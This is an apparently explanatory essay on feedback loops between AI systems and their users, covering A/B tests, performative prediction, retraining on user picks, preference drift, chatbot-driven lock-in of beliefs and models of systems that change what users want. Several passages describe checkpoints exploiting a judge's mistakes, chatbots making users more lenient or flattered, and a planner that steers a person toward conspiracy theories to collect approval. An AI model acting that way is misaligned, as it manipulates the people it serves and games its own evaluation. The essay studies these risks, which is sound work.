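A training run produces many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different times. Developers often choose between them with a fixed test. *PragReST* (2026), which trains language models to understand implied meaning, scores every checkpoint on the same held-out questions with the same automated judge and keeps the most accurate one. That judge also supplied the reward in training, so a checkpoint could score highest by exploiting the judge's mistakes. But no checkpoint has changed the judge before being scored, so rater drift cannot affect the choice.

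Tests with human annotators can come close to this. Before releasing a version, Nie and colleagues had annotators chat with the new and old models side by side. After each turn, the software picked one of the two replies at random to continue the conversation, regardless of which one the annotator had preferred. This kept the conversation from drifting towards either model's strengths for long, and any change in the annotator's mood or standards affected the judgement of both.

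In an A/B test, each version's score comes from its own users. If a version in Nie and colleagues' week-long tests made people more eager to chat by the seventh day, that counted in its favor. The change could be a useful discovery, a passing novelty or a new habit, and the engagement figures alone would not distinguish them.

Launching the winner then exposes all users to it and lets it influence the next version. Nie and colleagues trained each version from the same base model, Llama 3.1, so a chatbot's weights did not carry over to the next version, but its habits could, through the recent conversations in the training data.

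Developers can stop later versions from inheriting a trait, though. The share of replies with emojis rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. The team then changed its annotation guidelines and training data, and emoji use fell in versions 13 to 15. Emojis are easy to count, but a slight tendency to make users less critical might persist for many versions before anyone noticed it.

No published A/B test appears to show that a chatbot version won because it made its users more lenient. Such tests have the structure needed for this to happen, but it is unknown whether chatbots change their users enough during a test.

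### How much short tests limit the problem

Most tests may end before a version's effect on its users can raise its ratings. In the invented example, B is rated 5.9 after one week, against 6.0 for the other version. The two are tied after two weeks, and B is ahead only after that. If the developer averaged all four weekly ratings, B would win by only 0.05 points.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Typical tests last between three days and three months, and the experts thought it rare for a change to help at first and do harm later. The paper cites a Netflix analysis of 200 tests in which the two-week and two-month results supported the same decision 95% of the time. It adds that chatbot developers may face a similar problem in predicting long-term effects.

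Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions. Facebook switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked trashy or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered after three months and later exceeded that of the comparison group.

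In both cases, a longer test would have led to a better decision, because results shifted towards the better content over time. In the invented example, however, a longer test helps the worse version. A developer who does not know which way users will drift therefore cannot choose the right test length in advance.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this drift in users' behavior. Its experiments kept some people on a changed version of the search page, usually for about three months. A comparison group saw the same changed page on a given day but had almost always seen the normal one before. If the two groups clicked on ads at different rates that day, the difference had to come from their past experience.

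*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports tests of ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. Each test group's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, which the paper attributes to the quality of the ads that people had previously seen or clicked on. This is good evidence that versions of a real system can differ in how they change people's responses, and that such changes can outlast a typical A/B test.

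But the drift worked against low-quality ads, because people who had seen them became less willing to click. Google changed how it ranked ads and, over two years, cut the number on its mobile search page by about half. If users of a flattering chatbot also grew tired of it, selection over a longer period would work against flattery. The appeal of the warm versions faded in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues described earlier, which suggests this could happen.

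### How mixing users and adding other measures change the outcome

People often use more than one chatbot, and they talk to one another. If some of the people rating each version in the example had spent the four weeks with the other version, B would win only if more than 75% of each version's ratings came from its own users. Modest mixing therefore may not change the result.

Users can also leave, which can raise an average rating without changing anyone's judgement. Suppose half of a chatbot's users rate it 8 and half rate it 4, for an average of 6. If half of the critical users leave, the average rises to about 6.7. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows mathematically that an A/B test can show higher retention for a new algorithm that will retain fewer users in the long run. An early gain in one group can hide a loss that builds up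 later in a larger group.

Nie and colleagues' measure of engagement depth is vulnerable to this problem because it covers only active users, so it would tend to rise if the least interested ones left. They also report engagement breadth, which includes everyone assigned to a version and would fall if people stopped using it. Together, the two measures can show a loss of users, but not a change in the standards of those who stay.

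Developers look at more than users' reactions. Sigerson and colleagues' experts agreed that estimates from A/B tests are only one part of a launch decision. Han and colleagues recommend checking predicted hearts alongside helpfulness, factuality and safety. Choosing by hearts alone would have favoured the version from the goodbyes example over a more moderate one. The moderate version received only 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness fell much less (4%).

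In the invented example, B leads A by 0.2 points on ratings and trails it by 0.2 on quality. If the developer also had an accurate measure of quality that users could not influence, and gave it more than half the weight, the developer would choose A. Such a measure is hard to find for advice or companionship.

A minimum standard can work without any weighting, but it has to stay fixed. If the developer accepts any version that is no more than 0.2 points worse than the last, all five launches will pass, whereas if quality must never fall below 5.7, the first will pass and the second will fail. Nie and colleagues deployed only models that had passed automated safety checks and a review by red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour. Such checks limit the damage from selection only in the areas they cover, and only if a bad result can stop the launch of a version that users seem to like. In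 April 2025, expert testers were uneasy about an update to GPT-4o, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

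## Retraining when preferences follow the model

Choosing between finished versions of a model can reward influence on users, and repeatedly retraining a model on recent data can also create a feedback loop. After enough rounds, the model and its users may stop changing each other. For simplified kinds of users, theorists have worked out when this happens and where the process ends up.

### Stable models and good models

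A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let D(M) be the data that people produce when a developer deploys model M, and let the loss be the error that training minimises. Retraining then follows the rule

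M_(t+1) = the model with the lowest average loss on D(M_t).

A model M* is stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces:

M* = the model with the lowest average loss on D(M*).

Retraining on those data returns M*, so the process stops there. But the process may never reach such a point. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and people respond so that the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise. With repeated retraining, the predictions then alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

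Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped) and

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how much the data change when the model changes by one unit, β is how much a change in the data alters the slope of the loss, and γ is how steeply the loss curves. People must respond to the model weakly enough that retraining still moves it towards a single point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

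The condition becomes stricter if people carry something over from earlier models, such as habits and tastes. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) gives an example in which retraining converges for any ε below 1 when people respond only to the current model, but needs ε below 0.5 when their previous state also matters. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that missing feedback can also undermine convergence when a system receives outcomes only for the cases it accepts. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

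Even when retraining converges, the stable model may be a poor one. Suppose a visitor has a 70% chance of clicking on a video when the model predicts 50%, and each extra ten points of predicted probability adds two points to the real chance, because the platform displays the video more prominently. A prediction of 75% is stable, since it produces a real chance of 75%. A prediction of 83% raises the real chance to only 77%, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188). This is because the higher prediction makes the visitor more likely to click, and behavior is easier to predict when it is closer to certain.

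The numbers come from a biased-coin example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), whose survey has the same main title, *Performative Prediction*, would call the gain from exaggerating "steering" rather than learning what people are already like. Even the model with the lowest possible loss may gain from steering, like the click predictor described earlier.

A stable model can even be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves this with an example. In its one-dimensional version, people respond to model M with the data point z = 0.75M, and the loss is M²/2 − Mz. The best model for a given z is M = z, so each round of retraining shrinks M by a quarter, toward 0. The loss at 0 is 0, while any other model, once deployed, would have a lower loss of −0.25M², so retraining converges on the worst model. The developer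 would see no sign of this, because 0 is the best model for the data collected while 0 is in use.

### When users pick the training data

Generative models can learn from their own outputs. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, and the one a user enlarges may end up in a dataset. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) showed that if developers retrain on such picks while users' preferences stay fixed, the model moves towards the outputs users like best and stops producing the rest. When users choose from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of retraining have the same effect as one run of RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t for departing from the original model, so each round lets the model move further from the original.

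Wei and colleagues let the preferences change as well. In each round, users see K outputs and pick one, the developer retrains the model on the picks, and users' preferences move towards what the new model produces. Each output x has a list of features, φ(x), such as its tone or topic, and users have a weight for each feature, w_t. The reward r_t(x) measures how well the features match the weights. Two equations describe a round:

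p_(t+1)(x) = (1 − η) · p_ref(x) + η · p_t(x) · H_t(x)

w_(t+1) = (1 − a) · w_t + a · (average features of the new model's outputs)

In the first equation, p_t(x) is the share of the model's outputs that are x. The number η is the fraction of training data that users picked from the model's outputs, and the rest is reference data from outside the loop, with shares p_ref. H_t(x) is the factor by which users' picks raise or lower the share of x. When K is very large, H_t(x) equals e^(τ·r_t(x)) divided by its average over the model's outputs, where τ is the sharpness of users' choices. The second equation is the averaging rule from Dana's feed, with a as the drift rate.

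If all the training data come from users' picks (η = 1), any output can become the only one the model produces, with users' weights matching that output's features exactly. Wei and colleagues prove that this happens if the model's outputs and users' preferences both start close enough to that state. Two outputs with the same features can coexist, because users have no reason to choose between them, so it is more accurate to say that one kind of output dominates.

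### An example with two outputs

Suppose a model can produce only two outputs, X and Y, whose features are orthogonal. It produces X 90% of the time, but users mildly prefer Y, with weights of 0.55 on Y and 0.45 on X. K is very large, τ is 1, and there is no reference data.

If preferences stay fixed, each round multiplies the odds of X against Y by e^(0.45 − 0.55), or about 0.905. The odds start at 9 to 1, so the model comes to favor Y, which users prefer, after ln 9 / 0.1, or about 22 rounds.

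When preferences drift at a rate of 0.5, X's share slips to 89.1% after one round. The new weight on X is half of 0.45 plus half of 0.891, which is 0.67. Users now prefer X, and its share starts to grow.

| Round | X's share, fixed preferences | X's share, drifting preferences | Drifting weight on X | Average reward by current weights | Average reward by original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
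| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 89% | 89% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 88% | 92% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 87% | 95% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 85% | 99% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 22 | 50% | Nearly 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The last two columns show the case with drift. Measured approval doubles within five rounds, while the same outputs become very slightly worse when judged by users' original weights. A model that produced only Y would have scored 0.55 by those weights.

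A drift rate of 0.5 is extreme, and X would win at that rate even if users had initially cared only about Y. But X also wins here when drift is much slower. At a rate of 0.01, X's share falls to about 82% by round 14, then recovers and takes over. Y wins only if the rate is below roughly 0.005. Users' initial preference for Y is mild and would take 22 rounds to prevail. Because X starts with a large lead, their preferences have time to shift toward X before then.

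### What the experiments tested

Wei and colleagues retrained real image and text generators in this way, but simulated the users. They used a classifier to identify the class of each output, then applied the formula for users' choices to select outputs. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the text from news stories on four topics.

| Generator | Users' initial taste | Picks as a share of training data | Result |
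|---|---|---|---|
| Main image model | Aeroplanes | 100% | Aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds |
| Main image model | Cats | 100% | Cats took over instead |
| Main image model | Aeroplanes or cats | 10% | All ten classes stayed close to equal |
| Second image model | Aeroplanes | 100% | Aeroplanes reached 58 to 59% in ten rounds, in each of three runs |
| GPT-2, a small language model | Sports | 100% | Sports exceeded 90% in ten rounds |

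Selection and reference data had the predicted effects in real generators, which learn imperfectly. GPT-2 produced an uneven mix of topics even when trained only on balanced news, but it still locked in without reference data.

Preference drift played little part in these experiments, because the simulated users began with a taste for only one class, which would have won even if preferences were fixed. The drift rate was 0.01, which over 20 rounds can move users at most 18% of the way towards what they see. When the researchers raised it to 0.3, aeroplanes took over more slowly, because the early mix of images pulled users towards liking every class. A test of the two-output example would need a model that mostly produces one thing and users who prefer another. It would be most informative with real people.

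### How much reference data is enough

Mixing in reference data can remove the dependence on where the system starts. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and its users converge to a single outcome if

η · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1,

where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) limits how strongly a change in the model carries through a round of picking and retraining, and L_w = 2τe^(4τ) does the same for a change in preferences. With τ = 1, η must be below about 0.003, so reference data would have to make up more than 99.7% of the training set. With the sharper choices used in the experiments (τ = 5), the condition would allow about one pick in every ten billion training examples.

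These are worst-case guarantees, and much less reference data can be enough. In the two-output example, if the reference data are half X and half Y, the only outcome is an even split as long as picks make up less than two thirds of the training data. If picks make up 80%, there are two stable outcomes, one with 81% X and the other with 81% Y, and the starting point determines which one the model reaches. The image model also showed a gradual change, with aeroplanes levelling off at around 50% when half of its training data were picks.

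So much reference data is necessary because users select among the outputs. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses language models that train on a mixture of real text and their own unselected outputs. Any constant share of fresh real text eventually brings such a model back to the real distribution. If 10% of each new training set is real, the gap between the model and the real distribution shrinks by a tenth every round. The model returns far more slowly if the developer also keeps all the old data, as many do. With the same 10% of real text in each addition, halving the gap would take more than a thousand rounds.

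When users select among a model's outputs, their picks push the model away from the reference data in every round, so it settles somewhere between that data and what the picks favor. Malicious users can push harder. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model against picks designed to mislead it.

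### Lasting tastes and boredom

Hardt's main result is more hopeful than Wei and colleagues'. It assumes that part of every outcome is beyond the model's influence. Suppose the time people spend on a video is a weighted average of the time its quality deserves (10%) and the time the platform predicts (90%), because predictions determine how prominently videos appear. Video A deserves 8 minutes and video B deserves 6, but the model initially predicts 4 for A and 9 for B. Each round of retraining removes a tenth of each remaining error, and A moves ahead after 12 rounds. Hardt also proves that if the model's influence is even stronger, retraining can recover the correct ranking, though not the correct values, provided that the developer keeps the predictions from growing without limit.

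In Wei and colleagues' setup, the weight of users' original preferences after t rounds is (1 − a)^t, which shrinks toward zero. But real people's upbringings, jobs and friends keep influencing what they like.

In the two-output example, a lasting taste helps less than Hardt's result might suggest. Suppose a fraction s of users' taste stays at 0.45 for X and 0.55 for Y, while the rest follows the model. Once X fills almost all the output, the weight on X is (1 − s) + 0.45s. This is above one half unless s exceeds 0.91, so X stays dominant even if nine tenths of users' taste never changes. If the lasting weights were 0.1 and 0.9, an s of 0.56 would be enough to end X's dominance. The two theories differ because Hardt's model predicts average outcomes, so even a small lasting influence shifts every prediction. Retraining on picks multiplies shares, so the output users currently prefer gains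 in every round, however slight the preference. A weak lasting taste can therefore correct a recommender's predictions but fail to bring back a kind of answer that has nearly disappeared.

The drift rule also assumes that people never tire of anything. According to *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a review of more than 20 years of experiments found that liking rises over the first few exposures, peaks and then falls. In *Changing the Tune*, listeners' liking for music that expressed one emotion fell as they heard more of it. *CIRS* (2022) reports a similar pattern among 7,176 users of a video platform. They watched less of a recommended video and spent less time in its comments when the platform had recently shown them more videos like it.

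Strong boredom can prevent lock-in, but moderate boredom only delays it. Suppose boredom subtracts c times an output's share of the total from that output's reward. Once X dominates and users' weights have followed, X's reward is 1 − c and Y's is 0, so X's share falls only if c is greater than 1.

Which effect matters more may depend on the kind of rater. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* notes that liking tends to rise when studies expose people to something first and ask for their opinion later, whereas ratings tend to fall when people judge throughout. Ordinary chatbot users are more like the first group and paid annotators more like the second, so repeated exposure to the same outputs might raise users' ratings and lower annotators'. Existing opinions matter too. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure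 effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, found that repeated exposure made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more appealing but had no effect on unpleasant or very pleasant ones. If chatbot answers work the same way, drift should be strongest where people have no firm view, such as on tone and style.

Limiting how fast preferences can move would not be enough to prevent lock-in. Wei and colleagues discuss users whose response levels off when the model is far from their tastes. This limits how far their preferences move in each step, but they keep moving until they match the model, so every end state in which the model produces only one output remains possible. The researchers leave open what happens when several groups with different tastes train the same model.

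### Whether the stable outcome is a good one

Reference data can make the outcome independent of the starting point without making it better. Suppose the reference data in the two-output example are 90% X and make up half of each training set. There is again a single stable outcome, in which the model produces X about 94% of the time and users who began by preferring Y end up with a weight of 0.94 on X. Their average reward has risen from 0.46 to 0.88, although the outputs have hardly changed and are no better by the users' original weights. If Y was the more accurate kind of answer, the reference data have led the model to settle on mostly producing the less accurate kind.

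A developer can choose the reference data to avoid a particular loss. Wei and colleagues designed a mixture to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more of the images each, at the lowest collection cost. The mixture met this goal when picks made up 67% of the training data, whereas a balanced mixture failed for all four classes even at 50%. In the text experiment, a similar design raised the share of world news to 14%, just short of its 15% target. The researchers call the method "value-neutral" because it preserves whatever the designer selects and could equally be used to filter something out.

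The method also relies on reference data that stay outside the loop. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that AI assistance changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write. If a developer collected new text from people whose tastes had already shifted toward the model's outputs, the reference data would shift too, and an output that had taken over would also dominate them. Text written before the model existed avoids this problem but, like freezing raters' early preferences, can preserve old mistakes.

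## Shared false beliefs across a population of users

A chatbot that learns from all its users can pass one person's opinion on to everyone else, and eventually back to that person. Qiu and colleagues' lock-in hypothesis is that this exchange will lead a population to converge on false beliefs that are then hard to change with opposing evidence. For this to happen, it is enough that users and the chatbot treat each other as independent sources when much of what they hear is their own earlier opinion coming back. Users don't have to be gullible, and the chatbot doesn't have to flatter them.

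### How the same evidence gets counted twice

In the mathematical version, a chatbot and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes a new measurement every round, with random errors that cancel out over time. She keeps a private average of her measurements and mixes it with the chatbot's latest estimate to form a combined belief. The chatbot receives only the combined beliefs, so it can't separate a user's measurements from the influence of its own earlier estimates.

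Each belief has a level of confidence, which sets its weight in the mixture. The chatbot discounts each user's confidence by a trust value λ₁, and users discount the chatbot's by λ₂:

chatbot's confidence = its own evidence + λ₁ × the users' total confidence

user's confidence = her own evidence + λ₂ × the chatbot's confidence

Suppose there are 100 users, and trust between each user and the chatbot is 0.11 in each direction. Each user starts with one measurement, worth 1 unit of confidence. The chatbot's estimate combines 0.11 units from each user, for a total of 11. Each user discounts this estimate to 0.11 × 11 = 1.21 units and adds it to her own evidence. This pooling is useful so far, because 99% of what she hears comes from other people's measurements.

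The double counting starts when the chatbot consults the users again. It now takes back 0.11 × 1.21 units of its own earlier estimate from each of them, or 13.3 units in total. The original 11 units have grown by 21% without any new evidence. In general, each round trip multiplies the old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

| Trust in each direction | Echo after 1 round trip | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
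| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 | Almost 0 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 | About 13,800 |

A round trip takes two rounds, so a user makes only 100 new measurements in 50 trips. If the echo has grown nearly 14,000-fold by then, those measurements hardly affect what she believes.

Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but not if it is above 1. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 each way is enough to prevent convergence. The theorem in the main text uses the symbol for the private average, which must be a slip, because an average of more and more unbiased measurements converges to the truth regardless of trust. The proof in the appendix tracks the error in the combined belief instead.

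### How wrong a locked-in belief would be

Above the threshold, the group never reaches the exact truth, but it can end up close. In the example, the frozen belief is a weighted average of what all 100 users measured in the early rounds. If the chatbot makes no measurements of its own, this belief is typically off by about 2% of the usual error in a single measurement. A user working alone would need roughly 2,100 measurements to be as accurate.

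The greater danger is that the belief stops responding to evidence. If the true value changed after 100 rounds, or if the early measurements shared a bias that later ones lacked, the group would keep the old answer and be almost certain of it.

In this model, lock-in also lasts only while trust stays high enough. The paper defines lock-in as irreversible, and an extension of the proof covers trust that varies between users and changes slowly, provided that the combined effect stays above the threshold. But if trust in the example fell to 0.09, the echo would shrink by 19% on every trip, and the users' own measurements would eventually outweigh it.

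The threshold falls as the number of users rises, so it looks easy to cross. Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust each member of a large group less. For example, a poll of five million can sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the chatbot counted the users' average opinion as one opinion, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning that users would have to trust the chatbot's reported confidence more than their own, regardless of how many users there were. Nobody appears to have measured either trust value for a real chatbot.

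### A theory about the speed of updating

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find a different threshold. Everyone in their model starts with one piece of evidence and never gets more. People repeatedly average the opinions of those around them with the output of an AI, which trains on the population's current opinions. They always reach a consensus, but the consensus may give some people's starting evidence too much weight.

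Even without AI, a majority's evidence can have disproportionate influence on the consensus. Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority, and people are five times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups. The majority's evidence then has 76% of the influence, although the group makes up only 67% of the population. If both groups rely on the AI equally, an AI that takes more than 80% of its training weight from the majority always makes the final consensus worse.

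Other training weights can improve the consensus. If the AI updates slowly, some choices of weights do so reliably across the range of networks and levels of reliance that Acemoglu and colleagues consider, but almost none do if it updates quickly. In the lock-in model, by contrast, slower updating would let more measurements inform the belief before it froze, but the belief would still freeze.

Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that separate AIs for each topic improve learning on every topic, whereas replacing them with one general AI worsens learning on at least one. The specialised AIs do better because each trains only on people with first-hand knowledge of its topic. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) similarly finds that a shared model can reduce diversity in writing style and that personalised models can preserve it. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalisation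 replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. But their own threshold is harder to reach in a small one. With one user per chatbot, λ₁λ₂ must exceed 1, so at least one side has to trust the other more than its own evidence.

### A simulation with language-model agents

Qiu and colleagues also replaced the equations with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents held opinions on four questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. The same model also played an "authority" that received opinions from the group. In each round, every agent consulted the authority and then updated its opinion.

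The agents' opinions about Ginsburg started in two groups, with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, they clustered around 0.9. The agents converged near one end of the scale on all four questions, and the result held across eight runs.

The researchers' instructions made this outcome more likely. They told the agents that the authority was an expert and that each agent must take an unambiguous stance. They also told the authority to choose one of the existing opinions, which gave new ones little chance to appear. The agents received no outside evidence, and the questions have no agreed correct answer, so the simulation can show a loss of diversity but not convergence on a falsehood. The researchers report no run in which the authority ignored the agents' opinions. Such a run would have shown how much the feedback loop added to the effect of simple deference.

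An earlier simulation, which the team discarded, shows how much such details matter. Simulated users learned from a tutor and updated a shared list of statements. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the list: research integrity in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. The takeover disappeared when the researchers removed the list's 100-item limit, and they concluded that the limit was the main cause.

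### What changed in real conversations

For evidence from people, the team used WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. Language models extracted short concepts, such as "climate change", and a clustering program arranged about 5.4 million of them into nested groups. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

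The main measure of diversity takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest group in the tree that contains both. If the tree has T concepts and this group has C, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/C) / log T.

A score of 1 means that the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means that they are all identical. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest group containing both concepts in each pair had 1,000 members. Even a little exact repetition lowers the score sharply. If 99% of pairs were unrelated and 1% were identical, the score would be 0.33.

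Qiu and colleagues tested whether diversity fell over time and whether its trend turned downward when the site switched to a new version of a model. They had enough data to test three switches, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4. They also followed the most active 1% of users individually, and repeated the tests with five other measures or selections of data.

| Test | Main measure | Other five measures |
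|---|---|---|
| Trend over time, GPT-4 | Down | Mostly down |
| Trend over time, GPT-3.5 | Up | Up on two, down on two, no significant trend on one |
| First GPT-3.5 switch | Turned downward | Turned downward on all five |
| Second GPT-3.5 switch | Turned downward | Turned downward on one, no significant change on four |
| GPT-4 switch | Turned downward | Mostly turned downward |
| Most active users after switches | Down, but not significantly (p = 0.07) | Down on all five, significantly on two |

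The breaks at the switches are the stronger result. A general decline should also have appeared with GPT-3.5, but diversity rose there on the main measure. The six measures overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among six separate studies would be.

### Other explanations for the breaks

The method assumes that anything else affecting diversity changes smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend can be attributed to the new version. Even if that holds, a new version differs from the old one in much more than its recent training data. If it refused political questions more often, for instance, users would soon send fewer of them, and the trend would bend even if users' beliefs had not passed through training and back to them.

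Automated traffic is another possible cause. The filter removed a conversation only if more than 75 others began with the same 75 characters, so smaller batches of near-identical prompts stayed in. Support for the hypotheses grew stronger when the researchers put the removed conversations back, so any automated traffic the filter missed could also have strengthened it, especially because the measure is so sensitive to repetition.

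The mix of users may have changed too. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months in 2024. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individuals, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. The study shows how a population's messages can change while most people's habits stay the same, though it did not measure diversity of concepts. Qiu and colleagues' analysis of individual users guards against the effect of a changing mix of users, but its results are weaker than those for the whole population.

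Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat users were unusually proficient and differed greatly from Copilot users. OpenAI may never have trained on the WildChat conversations. Qiu and colleagues argue that this does not matter as long as WildChat resembles the use of GPT models in general, but the comparison with Copilot casts doubt on that resemblance.

Even if the diversity of messages did fall, the diversity of beliefs may not have. Someone who argues for a carbon tax and someone who argues against it both contribute the concept "carbon tax", so a population could come to agree completely about the tax without changing the measure. The measure could also change because people began using the chatbot for different tasks, even if their beliefs stayed the same. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which also draws on WildChat, reports that the mix of topics changed substantially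 over time.

### What later studies found

Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on another chatbot's data. The closest long-term study, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite trend in topics. It collected the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who had used the chatbot for an average of about two years. Over time, they brought it a wider range of topics, including more about health. But the share of conversations in which they took up at least one of the chatbot's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, so the chatbot may have gained influence over where conversations went even as the range of topics widened. The study included only people with at least 100 conversations, and it did not track their opinions.

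Studies of writing also give mixed results. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found that vocabulary in papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, had become more varied, although authors shared more four-word phrases than in the previous decade. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) found that code submitted to programming contests had become more alike in wording, but found no sign that contestants' approaches had converged.

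Opinions can also converge for good reasons, though this would still look like a loss on a measure of diversity alone. *DeliberationBench* (2026) analysed 4,088 conversations about policy and found that six language models shifted people's views in very similar ways, which is one condition for a shared error. But the shifts also resembled those in deliberative polls, where people read about an issue and then discuss it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot, which reduced both polarisation and errors, also narrowed the gap between opposing groups' guesses about what other people would choose.

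### Forces that work against lock-in

Research on conspiracy theories challenges the second half of the hypothesis, that established beliefs resist evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans. When an AI argued in conversation against a conspiracy theory that a participant believed, the participant's belief fell substantially. The effect persisted when the researchers told participants about the AI's aim, halved the length of its replies or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

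These participants already believed the conspiracy theory, but relevant evidence still shifted their views. That evidence had to come from a source other than the believers. A chatbot that had learned the theory from its users and treated them as reliable might not have presented that evidence.

In the lock-in model, the threshold for lock-in does not depend on the quality of anyone's measurements. Better outside evidence makes the locked-in belief more accurate, but it cannot prevent lock-in unless someone also puts less trust in the opinions being echoed back. Fact-checking therefore helps most if it leads users to discount an unsupported answer (a lower λ₂), or if developers can tell which opinions came from the chatbot.

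Training on tasks with checkable answers could lower λ₁, the weight the chatbot gives users' opinions. Qiu and colleagues mention abilities learned independently of people as one force against lock-in, but do not say how strong it is. For example, a proof checker will reject a false theorem no matter how many users believe it. No such check exists for most moral and political questions, which the WildChat analysis focused on.

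Having the model reason for longer does not reliably correct a shared false belief. If a reasoner weighs evidence properly, its starting opinion should not predict which way that opinion will move. *Martingale Score* (2025) found that language models consistently failed this test and tended to move further towards the view they started with. A chatbot that had absorbed a false belief from its users could therefore become more confident in it by reasoning for longer.

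## Whose judgement counts after the judgement has changed

A shared false belief can be checked against the facts, but when a chatbot changes what people want or like, the people who would normally judge its answers are the ones who have changed. Measuring a proxy gap requires a fixed standard, v, and the examples so far have assumed one. In practice, someone has to choose between the user's judgement before the change, her judgement after it, and some other standard.

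### Bob's two judgements

Carroll and colleagues study this choice with a decision model in which a person's reward function, which scores each thing the system might do, can change. Standard models have one reward function, and the system tries to maximise the total score. In their model, each cognitive state θ has its own function, and the system's actions can move a person from one state to another. The designer must then decide which state's scores to add up.

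Bob, from the earlier example, scores each conspiracy theory at −100 by his original judgement and at +100 after seeing one changes his judgement. Suppose he also gives 10 points for each step he is left alone before the change.

| Steps | Left alone, scored at each moment | Steered, scored at each moment | Steered, scored by first judgement | Steered, scored by changed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
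| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Steering Bob scores 110 points less than leaving him alone on the first step and 90 points more on each later step. A system that maximizes the sum of his approval at each moment will therefore steer him if its planning horizon is longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two states and an irreversible change. If the person's average score after the change is higher than any he could give without it, a system with a long enough horizon will bring the change about. A larger initial loss only lengthens the horizon required.

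Bob's greater satisfaction at the end can justify steering him only if the earlier and later Bob use the same scale, so that 100 points from one cancel 100 from the other. In another of the paper's examples, a person in his first state gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. In his second state, he gives 25 and 20. Both versions of him prefer to be left alone, but over ten steps the system can collect 185 points by influencing him until the last step, compared with 50 by leaving him alone. It gains only because the second version gives both options higher scores.

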